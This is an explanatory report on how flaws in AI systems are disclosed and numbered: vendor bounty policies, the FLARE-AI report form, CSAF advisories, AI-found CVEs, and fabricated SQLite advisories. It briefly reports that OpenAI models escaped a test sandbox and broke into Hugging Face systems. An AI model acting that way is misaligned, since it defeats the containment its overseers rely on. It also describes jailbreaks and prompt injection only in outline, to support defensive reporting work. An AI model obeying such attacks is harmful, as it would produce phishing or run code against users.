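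A disclosure policy that does not mention AI may still cover it. The coding company Cursor has such a policy, yet it fixed a prompt injection flaw that let an attacker run code. Piao and colleagues classify 115 vendors whose policies don't mention AI as "silent". They classify another 103 as "restrictive", which makes the industry sound more hostile than it is, because 96 of those have no reporting channel and only seven refuse AI reports outright.

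### The vendors' reasons

Eight vendors excluded AI flaws that had no demonstrable impact on security, and seven regarded the behaviour as expected. Others objected that results were hard to reproduce, that the risk was low or that no direct fix was possible. Google excludes jailbreaks because they affect only "a user's own session" and may be infeasible to prevent completely. OpenAI also leaves jailbreaks out of its CVE policy. It argues that problems with a model's behaviour don't suit a bug bounty because a company can't fix them one at a time.

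Google's point about the user's session is reasonable when someone gets a chatbot to swear, but much weaker when the chatbot writes phishing emails, because the victims are outside the session. OpenAI and seven other vendors in the study accept such reports through a separate route, but none of them pays for reports sent that way.

Piao and colleagues criticize these explanations. They argue that a vendor that says nobody can fix a flaw directly is admitting that it sells a product it cannot fully repair. They compare this with the software industry's old habit of releasing products first and securing them later. They want vendors to track harmful output and share data with outside researchers, though they do not insist that bug bounties cover such output.

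They also compared the policies with 320 incidents involving these vendors in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of the vendors accepted reports about such problems. The mismatch is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because the database relies heavily on news stories, and companies often fix technical vulnerabilities without publicity.

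Researchers with good contacts have trouble too. Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* describes the experience of FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests many leading developers' models before release. The developers listen to its findings but dispute their severity, set their own timetables and do not promise to act. OpenAI and Anthropic run bug bounties for jailbreaks that produce information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To take part, a researcher must be accepted, sign a non-disclosure agreement and get permission before telling anyone else. Someone who found a jailbreak that works on eight companies' models could therefore need the first company's permission to warn the other seven.

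### Coordinated flaw disclosure

In 2024, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee proposed coordinated flaw disclosure, which would extend coordinated disclosure from vulnerabilities to all kinds of AI flaws. Under their proposal, the developer's model card defines which behaviour is in scope. A person who finds a flaw submits evidence that the model departs from the card, and an independent panel settles any dispute.

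As with the hazards in Red Hat's proposal, the evidence usually has to be statistical. Suppose a model card says that a model will not reveal people's home addresses. A finder who reports getting an address in 30 of 200 attempts, and supplies the prompts and settings, gives the developer a rate to check (about 10% to 20%, at 95% confidence), which a single screenshot would not.

The process was tried in 2024 at Generative Red Team 2, an event at the DEF CON hacking conference where participants looked for flaws in a model. AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration*, written by the organiser who devised the process, says the original proposal did not discuss drawbacks, mostly because nobody had tested the process. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), including Ghosh, consider the event proof that the method is feasible at scale. But participants at an organised event have agreed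 to the panel in advance. A company seems less likely to let outsiders rule on a flaw in its main product, particularly if the ruling would oblige it to retrain a model.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and others, 2025) calls for standard flaw reports for general-purpose models, legal protection for researchers, and a way to relay reports along the chain of companies that use a model. HackerOne, a bug bounty company whose staff were among the co-authors, presents the paper as an adaptation of methods that already work in cybersecurity.

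Researchers need legal protection because testing a model for flaws can break its terms of use, and they may then lose their accounts or be sued. A safe harbour is a company's promise not to take action against people who test in good faith and follow its rules. Bugcrowd, another bug bounty company, argues that without safe harbours the industry could stifle research that would make AI safer. Both companies earn money from reporting programmes, but researchers do need the protection. Piao and colleagues found a safe harbour in 67% of the policies that mention AI and only 18% of the others. A company can promise this only for its own products, so someone who tests one jailbreak on eight services needs a safe harbour that covers each one.

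### Twelve reporting systems compared

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. They included the forms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, government and security bodies such as CISA and CERT/CC, and several public databases. The systems have little in common:

- The number of fields ranges from 7 on OpenAI's security form to 53 on MITRE's form for AI incidents.
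- Three allow anonymous reports.
- Eight have a process for coordinating with other organisations.
- Nine offer a way to make the flaw public.
- One gives guidance on child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal to possess even as evidence.

Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, the user's location and how the user reached the model, since the same model may behave differently on a website and inside another company's product. Most reporting forms have a field for only the model's name or leave the other details to free text. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the finder has published the flaw or is about to, which affects how quickly everyone else must act.

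Finders can also report to public databases, which cannot fix a flaw but can show others that it exists. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, reviewed three of the main ones:

| Database | What it holds | Size or level of detail |
|---|---|---|
| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | Security, ethical and performance problems in models and datasets | 40 vulnerabilities, all from 2022 and 2023, and 10 reports, two of them from 2025 |
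| AI Incident Database | Harm or near-harm involving AI | 1,366 incidents by March 2026, drawn from 5,499 reports |
| MITRE ATLAS | Techniques that attackers use against AI | Structured descriptions of tactics and techniques |

AVID is the closest to a CVE list for AI, but it is far too small to serve as one. The AI Incident Database is much larger, but most of its entries contain only basic facts such as the date, the system and who was harmed. *Mind the Gap* (2024) argues more broadly that most AI reporting schemes do not focus on security. A jailbreak that has not yet hurt anyone does not fit neatly into AVID, the AI Incident Database or MITRE ATLAS. ATLAS would cover the technique, the AI Incident Database any resulting harm, and AVID the model's weakness.

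### One form for many recipients

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source form that creates one report and can send it to many organisations. They developed it with advice from 49 experts at 32 organisations between June and August 2025. The experts included 14 academics, 9 people from AI developers and 4 from coordination bodies. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had found.

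Finders wanted a short form and recipients wanted a detailed one. FLARE-AI therefore has six required fields and up to 30 in total, and it shows only those that are relevant to the case. It begins with three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intentions use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

If the answer to the third is yes, FLARE-AI refers the finder to the proper authorities and does not accept the report. The other two answers lead to four types of report:

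| | Malicious use is possible | Malicious use is not expected |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm has occurred** | Security incident | Real-world incident |
| **No harm yet** | Vulnerability | Hazard |

FLARE-AI uses "vulnerability" in a broader sense than is usual in security. A jailbreak that nobody has yet misused would count as one, so a CNA would have to check whether the flaw also meets the CVE Program's definition.

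The finished report is available in JSON and in JSON-LD, a form of JSON that links its terms to published definitions so that different organisations' programs can interpret them in the same way. Suppose that one prompt makes two invented models, Aria and Beacon, write phishing emails. Without the links to the definitions, the main part of the report might look like this:

```json
{
  "@type": "flare:AIFlawReport",
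  "schema:identifier": "report-118",
  "schema:dateCreated": "2026-09-14T10:20:00Z",
  "schema:description": "One prompt makes both models write phishing emails.",
  "flare:aiSystem": [
    { "@type": "schema:SoftwareApplication", "name": "Aria", "version": "2" },
    { "@type": "schema:SoftwareApplication", "name": "Beacon", "version": "5" }
  ],
  "flare:severity": "high",
  "flare:classification": {
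    "flare:realWorldHarm": false,
    "flare:maliciousUse": true,
    "flare:csamInvolved": false
  }
}
```

The finder can download this file and stop there. Otherwise, FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on its contents. In this case, it suggests the developers of Aria and Beacon because the report names their models, and CERT/CC because the flaw has security implications. If harm had occurred, it would also suggest an incident database. The finder chooses from the list, and FLARE-AI sends the report by email or through the recipient's software interface. Developers receive the full technical details, while incident databases receive only information that can be made public.

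### Turning a flaw report into a CSAF advisory

Longpre and colleagues designed the reports to work with CERT/CC's process, including its CSAF output. Some of the Aria and Beacon report converts easily:

```json
"vulnerabilities": [{
  "ids": [{
    "system_name": "FLARE-AI",
    "text": "report-118"
  }],
  "notes": [{
    "category": "description",
    "text": "One prompt makes both models write phishing emails."
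  }],
  "product_status": {
    "under_investigation": ["ARIA-2", "BEACON-5"]
  }
}]
```

The status is `under_investigation` because a finder can say only that the prompt worked on the day of the test. The developers have to confirm the flaw, work out which other versions have it and supply a remedy. Several other parts of a FLARE-AI report have no proper home in CSAF:

| In the FLARE-AI report | Nearest place in CSAF 2.0 | What goes wrong |
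|---|---|---|
| Severity for individuals and for society, rated separately | `aggregate_severity` | CSAF has one overall rating |
| Types of harm and groups of people affected | `threats` | Fixed categories become prose |
| Whether harm has occurred | `threats`, as an exploit status | Harm without an attacker does not fit |
| Policy that the behaviour may violate | A note | Programs cannot search for it reliably |
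| Session number, for finding the conversation in the developer's logs | None | A public advisory should leave it out |
| Steps to reproduce the flaw | A note | Publishing them could spread the attack |
| When the finder plans to publish | None | Recipients lose their deadline |

CSAF is also poorly suited to recording replies from several vendors. Its `involvements` field can record that a vendor is working on a problem or disputes it, but it identifies the vendor only by role. A file fails validation if it has two entries for the same role on the same date. CERT/CC contacted five companies on 6 March 2025, so it would have had to describe their responses in prose or split them among several advisories.

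The VEX conversion also needs work. Longpre and colleagues list the VEX statuses as "exploited, investigating, remediated". The last two correspond to VEX's "under investigation" and "fixed", but VEX has no "exploited" status. Their list also omits "affected" and "not affected", the two statuses that customers need most.

Conversion also depends on finders filling in the fields accurately. In the sample report that Longpre and colleagues provide, the description states that a researcher extracted part of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, but the field for the affected system lists GPT-3.5-Turbo. A program that matched reports to models using this field would miss both. The sample also states that harm has occurred, although the researcher discovered the flaw through testing. If specialists make these mistakes in a demonstration, members of the public probably will too, and someone will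 need to check each report before turning it into an advisory.

### Whether FLARE-AI has helped

Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms* reports that FLARE-AI connects to VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to exchange messages with finders and vendors. CERT/CC and the AI Security Incident Response Team will review the reports and, where they see good reason, arrange disclosure with the developers and with companies that build on their models. Several other organisations have also committed to receiving reports from FLARE-AI.

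No published study measures whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes, and Longpre and colleagues leave that question to future work. The trials with security researchers found confusing terms and missing "unknown" options in the form, but did not compare it with other forms. The most useful figure would be how often a report sent to one developer now reaches another whose model has the same flaw.

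Easier reporting could also overwhelm the recipients. Security researchers warned Longpre and colleagues that people might submit many reports of the same flaw with slightly different prompts, and FLARE-AI can send each report to dozens of organisations. The researchers suggested using software to detect reports with similar meanings. It would have to avoid treating all similar reports as duplicates, because two similar prompts may exploit different weaknesses.

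A collection of reports on unfixed flaws would be valuable to attackers. FLARE-AI reduces this danger by not keeping reports on its servers by default. However, Longpre and colleagues also describe an interface that lets organisations search for and retrieve reports, which requires someone to store them.

### Secrecy among competitors

Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share flaw reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models probably have the same flaw. A company that shares a report reveals a weakness in its own product and helps a rival that may never share reports in return. A neutral coordinator such as CERT/CC avoids part of this problem because it can tell one developer about a jailbreak without explaining how another fixed it.

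Companies also learn a lot from failures that no outsider reports. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a plan that NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance, which has more than 120 member organisations, announced in August. Under the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), companies would confidentially report AI security incidents and near misses, notify anyone affected, and analyse the causes together. The exchange could then publish tests, detection rules and recommended settings, and no single vendor would control its findings.

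Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Muncaster that such an exchange is needed because there is "no patch to issue" when an AI agent finds and uses access it should not have had. Krell expects reports of near misses to be the most valuable, since companies seldom publish them. A more serious case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped the isolation around an internal security test and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Other developers that run such tests would want to know how the isolation failed, and an advisory listing affected product versions would not include that.

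SAFE is still a proposal, and its backers have asked the wider community to help write the rules. Companies may hesitate to join if a shared report could be used against them in court. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies some protection when they share information about cyber threats and defences, but it is due to lapse on 11 December 2026. In November, a federal AI task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, but it announced no new protection. Even if Congress renews the act, it may not cover sharing information about a jailbreak that produces hate speech, because such a jailbreak is hard to describe as a cyber threat.

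### Models and users beyond the developer's reach

An embargo on an ordinary vulnerability ends when a patch is ready. An embargo on a flaw in a hosted model can follow a similar schedule, because the developer can add a filter or replace the model for everyone. DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral also release models for people to download. Changing a hosted service doesn't affect those copies, so publishing a jailbreak exposes them no matter how long the embargo lasted.

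Better weights may not solve the problem either. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that patches for machine-learning vulnerabilities often fix the flaw only partly and can make the system perform worse. It recommends that disclosures focus on mitigations. For a downloaded model, that could mean telling operators to add a filter, block the model's access to certain tools or stop using it for a particular task.

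Someone still has to contact those operators. The developer of a hosted model can at least email its direct customers. With a downloadable model, nobody has a list of the companies using it or of the people who use those companies' products. Longpre and colleagues have not yet extended FLARE-AI to flaws that spread through fine-tuned models or shared training data.

Piao and colleagues recommend that companies building on someone else's model either accept reports and forward them to the model's developer, or say publicly which model they use so that finders can contact the developer themselves. Warnings about flaws must also reach the companies that build on the model. A public advisory is probably the only practical way to do this, provided that those companies record in their AIBOMs which models they use.

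### Publishing a warning without the attack

A public advisory about a jailbreak can teach readers how to carry it out. This is less of a problem for ordinary software, where an advisory can say that a malformed file crashes a program without including the file. In its 2025 note, CERT/CC described both methods in general terms without printing complete prompts, but an experienced reader could probably have reconstructed them. That level of detail was defensible for low-severity jailbreaks that vendors had already begun to block, but it would be reckless for a jailbreak that reliably produced instructions for a biological weapon.

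The better approach is to split the information between two advisories. A public advisory can name the affected models and versions, describe the kind of request they fail to refuse, and tell operators what to do. The prompt itself can go in a restricted advisory, marked with CSAF's Traffic Light Protocol labels, for developers and a few trusted testers. A company that has fine-tuned an affected model could not test its own copy without the prompt, so the developer or a coordinator would need to run the test for it.

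Restricted advisories also give developers more control over what the public learns. A company could call a flaw too dangerous to discuss when it is only embarrassing, and a non-disclosure agreement like those Gleave describes would prevent the finder from objecting. An independent coordinator should therefore receive the full report along with the developers. The coordinator could check whether the secrecy is justified and, if a developer does nothing, at least disclose that the flaw exists.

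### The proposed AI information-sharing centre

The US government has proposed an Information Sharing and Analysis Center for AI (AI-ISAC), which could do some of this work. An ISAC is an organisation through which companies in one industry privately exchange information about threats. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the AI Action Plan of July 2025 asked the White House cyber office, the Department of Homeland Security and the Commerce Department's AI standards centre to set up the AI-ISAC.

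In February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said that government and industry were still discussing the centre and that he did not know when it would be ready, as Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports. There has been no sign of a launch since. The coordination group that the White House announced in July, described in Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), has the different job of sharing vulnerabilities that AI finds in other software.

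Companies disagree about whether the AI-ISAC should exist. Palo Alto Networks supports it as a way to connect AI security with established methods of sharing vulnerabilities. IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's information-sharing centre, argues in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* for using existing centres instead. IT-ISAC has an obvious interest in that outcome, but hospitals and banks already belong to centres for their industries and would hear about attacks on AI products there. Those centres are less suited to a jailbreak that affects eight model developers, because the developers need to compare technical details that a hospital could not use.

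A new centre would help with such a jailbreak only if it accepted reports from outsiders. ISACs mainly serve their members, and the people who find jailbreaks are often independent researchers. For now, someone who finds a flaw in several companies' models should probably report it to CERT/CC, directly or through FLARE-AI, before signing any company's non-disclosure agreement.

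## How AI-found vulnerabilities are straining the CVE system

The CVE registry that covers routers and web browsers also covers AI products, and it is growing fast. People now use AI to search all kinds of software for vulnerabilities, and the resulting records take up the time of the numbering authorities, NIST analysts and administrators who also handle vulnerabilities in PyTorch and Copilot. Delays probably hurt AI products more than most, because many depend on small open-source packages with no security team.

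### The growth in 2026

Submissions to the CVE list rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to NIST (2026), and they were nearly a third higher in the first three months of 2026 than a year earlier. Growth has sped up since then. November's total was nearly twice the monthly average for January to October, by Epoch AI's count. In February, FIRST, an international association of security response teams, had included totals above 100,000 for 2026 among its "realistic scenarios", CSO (2026) reported.

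NIST enriched 45% more CVE records in 2025 than in any earlier year, but its monthly average was only about a fifth of the number published in November.

### The argument that volume is not risk

On 30 July, the CVE Program held its online forum on AI-enabled discovery, for which more than 700 people from 70 countries registered. Several speakers thought the alarm was overdone. According to the CVE Program's notes, Jerry Gamblin of the security company Empirical Security argued in a talk called "The Vulnpocalypse is Cancelled" that CVE is only a naming system, and that a longer list partly reflects more organisations looking for and reporting vulnerabilities. Robert Hansen of Rude Evidence said that the number of published vulnerabilities is growing much faster than the number attackers use, and Ray Carney of Tenable made a similar point.

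The figures support Hansen only in part. CISA added 45% more vulnerabilities to its list of exploited ones in the year to 27 November than in 2025, while the number of CVE Records more than doubled. But if VulnCheck is right that attackers consistently exploit about 1.4% of vulnerabilities, the number exploited has also more than doubled, from about 670 in 2025 to nearly 1,500 in the first eleven months of 2026. CISA's list could be missing some of this increase because its entry conditions are strict.

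Somebody still has to look at the harmless records to find the dangerous ones. Gamblin's argument is a good reason for company directors not to panic, but it doesn't help the people who check reports and write records.

AI discoveries do not all become CVE Records immediately, because a person still has to review and coordinate each finding before publication. Ben Edwards, also of Empirical Security, looked for an AI effect in the number of records each CNA publishes. He saw signs of recent growth but, because of this delay, warned against relying on anecdotes. The forum took place four months before November's total, so the evidence for an AI effect is probably stronger now.

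### What people at the forum reported

Jay Jacobs of Empirical Security and Bob Lord, a security policy specialist, polled hundreds of the forum's participants. About half worked on receiving and checking reports, and 44% worked on assigning or publishing CVE IDs (people could choose more than one role). The answers are opinions from people who chose to attend an event about AI-found vulnerabilities, and the organisers treated the poll as a trial for a broader survey.

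Most respondents said that AI had increased their workload and that automation had brought limited relief. Some said they received at least ten times as many reports as before. Researchers tended to be more positive about automation than open-source maintainers, who mostly saw little reduction in manual work. A smaller group had noticed no meaningful change.

Participants disagreed about whether reports were getting better or worse. Many complained of duplicates, exaggerated severity and bugs with no effect on security, while others had seen better writing and more reliable demonstrations of attacks. Both can be true, because bad writing used to make a false report easy to spot, and an engineer can spend hours disproving a well-written one.

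Daniel Larson of CISA said that AI tools find vulnerabilities in abandoned projects and in components embedded in other software, where it may be unclear which CNA is responsible. These cases go to the CNAs of last resort, which must make decisions from incomplete information and depend on overworked suppliers to check it. The problem matters particularly for AI products because an AI agent assembled from dozens of small packages could easily contain several such components.

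### Which records NIST still enriches

NIST used to aim to enrich every record. Since 15 April 2026, it has given priority to three groups, which NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* defines:

| Record | What NIST does with it |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities in CISA's catalogue of exploited ones | Aims to enrich it within one business day of its addition to the catalogue |
| Software used within the federal government | Gives it priority |
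| Critical software, as defined under Executive Order 14028 | Gives it priority |
| Anything else | Lists it as "lowest priority", with no date for enrichment |
| Unenriched records the NVD published before 1 March 2026 | Moves them to "Not Scheduled" and may return to them if resources allow |

Anyone can email NIST to ask for a record to be enriched, but NIST promises only to review the request. It has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the CNA has supplied one. NIST scored EchoLeak lower than Microsoft did, and readers could compare the two scores. A similar record published today might carry only the vendor's score.

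None of the criteria mentions AI. Microsoft 365 Copilot should qualify if federal agencies use it. A framework or agent tool could also count as critical software, since the definition includes software that runs with elevated privileges or has direct access to computing resources. HexStrike AI, which can run commands with full control of a machine, seems to fit. However, Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026) gives more conventional examples: identity systems, operating systems, hypervisors and containers.

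The policy is sensible when there are too few analysts, but it probably favors AI products that need less help. Large vendors sell to the government and tend to be CNAs that can write detailed records themselves. A new agent tool from a small project is less likely to meet the criteria and more likely to need NIST's help.

### What a scanner lacks without enrichment

Take CVE-2026-78379, the vulnerability in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools that lets a crafted prompt run code without a person's consent. Amazon published the record in August, after NIST changed its policy. Suppose that NIST gives it the lowest priority:

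| What a scanner uses | What Amazon's record provides | What enrichment could add |
|---|---|---|
| Product and version | The package, and all versions before 0.8.5 | A CPE name, with the affected versions in a form scanners can match |
| Severity | 8.1 under CVSS 3.1 and 9.2 under CVSS 4.0 | Usually nothing, because Amazon has supplied scores |
| Type of weakness | CWE-1427, for prompt injection | A type from the subset of CWE that NIST uses |
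| Links | At least one public source | Tags that help readers sort the links |

A scanner that searches for Python packages by PURL can still find the vulnerable versions, but one that relies on CPE names will miss them unless Amazon or someone else has added the CPE name. If the scanner misses them, the administrator sees no alert, just as if the system were safe.

Amazon's CVE record is good. If the CNA doesn't make the product, the record can be as empty as MITRE's for Proofpoint, and a scanner has nothing to match until someone enriches it.

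The lack of a second score can also limit what an advisory includes. Example CERT could add a CVSS score to its PyTorch advisory only because NIST had supplied one in a version that CSAF 2.0 supports. Under the new policy, NIST would not routinely supply that second score, and without it the advisory would have to describe the severity in words.

Better records from CNAs would reduce the need for NIST's work. The pilot that lets suppliers add product status to CVE Records could also help.

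### Letting AI companies number what they find

AI developers can now find vulnerabilities in other people's software faster than the CVE Program's usual procedures can handle them. In response, the program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would let some developers assign CVE IDs to the vulnerabilities they discover. These developers would have to meet extra conditions as well as follow the ordinary CNA rules.

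Suppose that a model belonging to an invented company, Example Labs, finds a vulnerability in `pagefetch`, the library in the TripDesk agent. The process would be roughly as follows:

1. Example Labs reproduces the problem and has a person confirm it. It also identifies the affected versions, the type of weakness and where people download the library.
2. It checks the CVE Program's list of partners. If the library's supplier is a CNA, or appears there under another CNA, Example Labs may not assign an ID.
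3. It reads the library's security policy. If the policy names another CNA, Example Labs must work with that CNA unless restrictive terms make this impossible.
4. It contacts the maintainers, preferably with a proposed fix, and tells them that they can choose a CNA themselves.
5. If 72 hours pass and no other CNA has assigned an ID and published a record, Example Labs may do so.

Example Labs must also check for duplicates and consult its Root if the scope is unclear. It should not assign an ID if the attack works only in an unsupported or unrealistic installation. This rule should prevent some false alarms, though Example Labs might not know every way people deploy the library.

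The 72-hour limit is the most questionable part of the pilot. Under the ordinary rules, a Root can step in after 72 hours without a reply if the vulnerability is already public. In the pilot, the same period can apply to a vulnerability that nobody else knows about, so a volunteer could return from a long weekend to find it published without a fix. Example Labs should normally wait longer, because it must also follow a coordinated disclosure process and minimise avoidable exposure before a fix exists. But 72 hours is the minimum, and a company in a hurry could publish as soon as it has passed.

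Research presented at the July forum supports the human check. Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA warned that models can exaggerate severity when asked for a score directly, and do better when they assess each CVSS input against its definition. Obinna Okeke of Bowling Green State University found that models are better at recognising vulnerable code than at choosing its exact CWE type. The pilot requires a complete CWE mapping, so a person should check that field as well as the bug itself. The program also suggests using models to work out SSVC answers and compare possible fixes.

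The pilot runs for six months, after which a formal review will assess its results, risks, workload and value to people who use CVE Records. The program can then continue, change, expand, extend or end the pilot. Useful measures would include the share of records that the program later rejects and the share that had a fix available on the day of publication, whereas a count of new IDs would reward the companies for adding more records.

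It is unclear which companies have joined the pilot, because the program's description doesn't list any. Anthropic became a CNA in July 2026, but only for vulnerabilities in its own software, just as OpenAI is a CNA for its own products. That role does not authorise Anthropic to assign CVE IDs to vulnerabilities its models find in other people's code.

### Fifty-four invented vulnerabilities

In late July 2026, MITRE published CVE Records based on advisories from a newly created GitHub repository. Many of them described serious memory errors in SQLite, a small database engine built into a huge number of programs. In Berger (2026), in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, a researcher at the security company JFrog compared the claims with SQLite's source code:

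| Claim in an advisory | What the source code shows |
|---|---|
| Version 3.41.0 has a bug involving a function called `exprComputeOperands()` | SQLite's developers added that function in 2025, after that version |
| Version 3.51.3 fixes a bug in the file `expr.c` | The file did not change between 3.51.2 and 3.51.3 |
| The bug is at lines 3555 and 3575 of `json.c` | The file has only 2,706 lines in version 3.41.0 |
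| A function takes one argument | The real function takes two |

Berger then ran the supposed attacks against SQLite, and none of them triggered a memory error. A broader check found that 54 of the repository's 55 advisories were fabricated. The other described a real bug but had unverified details. Berger also ran the advisories through an AI-text detector, but such detectors make mistakes, and the missing code is much better evidence.

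On 29 July, SQLite's lead developer wrote in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* (Hipp, 2026) that security analysts had begun emailing about the records that morning. MITRE had not contacted the project. Hipp complained that MITRE accepted the records without validation but demanded validation before taking any down. MITRE appears to have rejected the whole batch on 31 July, according to *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* (Coopersmith, 2026). If so, the one real bug also lost its ID.

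Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, explains that CNAs assigning CVE IDs for other people's code mostly work on an "honor system". They trust the person requesting the ID because they often lack the money and equipment to reproduce the problem. This worked reasonably well when writing a plausible report took some expertise. AI has made such reports easy to produce, but checking them still takes time.

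Berger writes that the NVD also rated the false records critical and that CISA's added data matched that rating. Red Hat gave one of them the maximum score of 10.0 and lowered it to 7.6 a day later. A severity score describes how bad a vulnerability would be if the report were true, and all three organisations could have based their scores on the same invented text. An administrator could still easily mistake the scores for three independent confirmations that the vulnerabilities were real.

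Berger blames this partly on the NVD's backlog, and describes NIST's analysts as a former safety net who validated incoming records. That seems to overstate how much the old system checked. In NIST's own account of enrichment, analysts read public material and a colleague checks their work, but nobody reproduces the bug. So more analysts would not necessarily have caught the fabrications.

A program that acts on the records without checking them can do more damage than a person who loses time investigating one. Berger warns that an AI agent might search for the nonexistent function, invent a patch and introduce unnecessary changes. A CSAF validator would not catch that error in the record, but a company could reduce the risk by requiring its agent to find the vulnerable code and reproduce the attack before changing anything.

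Some checks take little effort, though. A program can test whether a file has as many lines as a report implies, or whether a function exists in the stated version. Jessy Ayala of the University of California, Irvine, told the July forum about a tool called MINT that will make such checks before a report reaches maintainers. It would probably have flagged several of the SQLite reports. A more careful fabricator would cite real functions, and then only a working demonstration of the attack would show that the vulnerability was real.

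Projects can also take control by becoming CNAs. When someone suggested this to Hipp, he replied, "Yikes, that's a lot of process." The volunteers who maintain many AI tools may well feel the same, and if they don't become CNAs, outsiders decide what gets published about their software.

### Repairing the data

CISA has responded by trying to improve the records at their source. In September, it published a white paper that defines dimensions of quality and links them to CISA's existing strategy, according to *Change on Horizon for CVE Program* (gHale, 2026). Fuller records would help scanners, particularly now that NIST enriches fewer records. But a complete record can still be false. At least one of the invented SQLite records had a proper product name and version.

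NIST is under pressure to fix the NVD. In May, the Commerce Department's Inspector General found significant operational and governance failures in the database and told NIST to plan how to address them, according to the think tank ITIF's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for Growing Cyber Risks* (2026). ITIF recommends better coordination between agencies and more modern infrastructure. Just Security's *NIST Can’t Keep Up. The Whole Digital Ecosystem Will Soon Feel It* argues that the United States is underfunding a public good.

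On 12 August, NIST asked the public 30 questions about modernising the NVD, with answers due by 13 October. The questions include whether today's identifiers, product names and severity scores are good enough for an AI-driven environment, as ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026) reports. NIST is also updating the CPE naming scheme and building an AI tool, V-etalon, to help with enrichment, according to NIST's *Shaping the NVD for the Future*.

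Automation is probably unavoidable at November's pace. But Galinkin and Okeke described weaknesses in severity scores and CWE types, which are two of the main things that enrichment adds. A tool that suggests answers for an analyst to check would be safer than one that publishes them directly, though it would save less time.

People disagree more about letting AI repair the software. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra told Poireault (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*, that AI fixes may suit test systems but not critical production systems, at least not yet. Chris Nims of the bank Capital One was more optimistic at the July forum. About 80% of the AI-written fixes he discussed needed no human changes, although people still reviewed them. Nims also said that engineers can spend longer debating whether a vulnerability is exploitable than it would take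 to fix it. In such cases, it makes more sense for a company to install the patch than to justify a "not affected" statement.

*The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* (Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek) proposes structural changes to the whole CVE ecosystem. The paper is a reply to NIST from the Institute for Security and Technology and the Software Safety Institute. Looking beyond NIST's database makes sense because NIST receives records only after a CNA has published them. For example, MITRE had already assigned CVE IDs to the invented SQLite vulnerabilities by the time NIST received the records.

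More CNAs could spread the work, and ENISA, as a Root, can recruit European ones. Gold Eagle, the US government's clearinghouse for AI-found vulnerabilities, could help identify duplicate reports. Ken Williams of Broadcom told the July forum that companies sometimes find a vulnerability themselves and then receive the same finding from outsiders months later. To match such reports early, a clearinghouse would have to hold details of unfixed vulnerabilities, which would make it an attractive target for attackers.

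### OpenAI's plan for the most serious vulnerabilities

Some vulnerabilities affect so many organisations that a private report to one vendor is not enough. In October 2026, the PHP project, whose programming language runs a large share of the world's websites, released emergency fixes for two critical vulnerabilities. The security company Calif had found one with an OpenAI model, and another company, Wiz, had independently found both. News of the vulnerabilities leaked before the fixes were ready, and organisations including the BBC temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

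OpenAI drew on its two months of work on these vulnerabilities to propose a five-stage process, which Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes:

1. The maintainers and researchers confirm the vulnerability, then build and test a fix. They also use AI models to look for ways around it.
2. Organisations that need a head start get early access. For example, a Linux distributor might adapt the fix to an older release.
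3. The responders bring in government agencies.
4. Once the fix and the publication plan are settled, the maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
5. After the release, the responders publish guidance and help people install the fix.

The maintainers decide who gets early access, based on how well an organisation can protect others, how long it needs and whether it can keep a secret. Each organisation receives only the details it needs.

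This process would suit a critical vulnerability in a shared AI framework. PyTorch disclosed its model-loading vulnerability in April 2025, and vLLM published its own advisory five days later. With advance notice, the two projects could have published on the same day, and Debian could have prepared a fix before then.

The obvious weakness of early notice is that the details could leak. If 50 organisations each had an independent 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak would be about 40%. OpenAI would revisit the timetable after a leak or an attack. It has asked maintainers and others how to weigh early notice against this risk, and how long the details should stay secret.

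It has also asked whether governments or operators should be allowed to use a vulnerability to patch systems they own or manage but can no longer log in to. This could secure neglected machines, but a faulty patch could break them, and nobody could log in to undo it.

The five stages take too much work to use for more than a few vulnerabilities. A bug in a small agent tool would still go through the ordinary process, where a volunteer would write the fix and the CVE record might not be enriched afterwards.

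## What European law requires when an AI product is attacked

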